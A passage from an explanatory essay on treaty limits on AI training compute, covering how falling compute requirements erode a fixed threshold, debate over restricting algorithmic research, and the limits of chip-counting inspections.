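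The significant quantity is deliberately cautious. It marks the point at which nobody can rule out a weapon any longer, although 25 kg of enriched uranium isn't itself a bomb. A limit on training would serve the same purpose, and reaching it wouldn't mean that the cheater had a dangerous AI. The limit would be a poor basis for declaring a model superhuman at strategy, since a company can use a huge amount of computing power to train a mediocre model. Its great advantage as a safety trigger is that inspectors don't need to know what the model can do.

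The trouble is that 25 kg stays 25 kg, whereas the computing power needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. If a dangerous model needs $C$ operations today, and the requirement halves every $h$ years, a fixed limit of $Q$ stops being enough after

$$h\,\log_2\frac{C}{Q}\ \text{years}$$

If the limit is one hundredth of today's requirement and the requirement halves every year, it will fall to the limit in about 6.6 years, or 3.3 years if it halves every six months. Nobody knows $C$ for a strategically superhuman agent, so nobody can say how much of this time has already passed.

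Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they concede that new development methods could weaken it. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such research is harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm with only a whiteboard, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether their idea is dangerous.

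Commenters on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's plan disagreed about how serious this gap is. One expected researchers who can communicate freely to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of such work, much as the United States restricts publications about nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on what researchers can say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case limiting chips would slow that progress too.

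Someone else asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and one of them learned of an extremely efficient algorithm. Both governments would then know it, and either could run it in secret on a few chips, so even the best inspectors could no longer detect cheating by counting chips. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that better hardware would cause the same problem. Once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, two countries that don't trust each other can no longer verify an agreement. He expects this within a few decades, and gives it as one reason not to make the pause too long.

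A limit on training also doesn't cover gains made after training, when developers can give a model better tools, let it work on a problem for longer or run thousands of copies. An agent that loses to the best human teams in a two-day exercise might beat them after its developer improves its memory and gives it a month. A treaty can also regulate large-scale use by counting the chips that run models, but inspectors couldn't tell from the count whether the agent had overtaken the human teams. They would still have to test it against those teams and lower the limit if it won.
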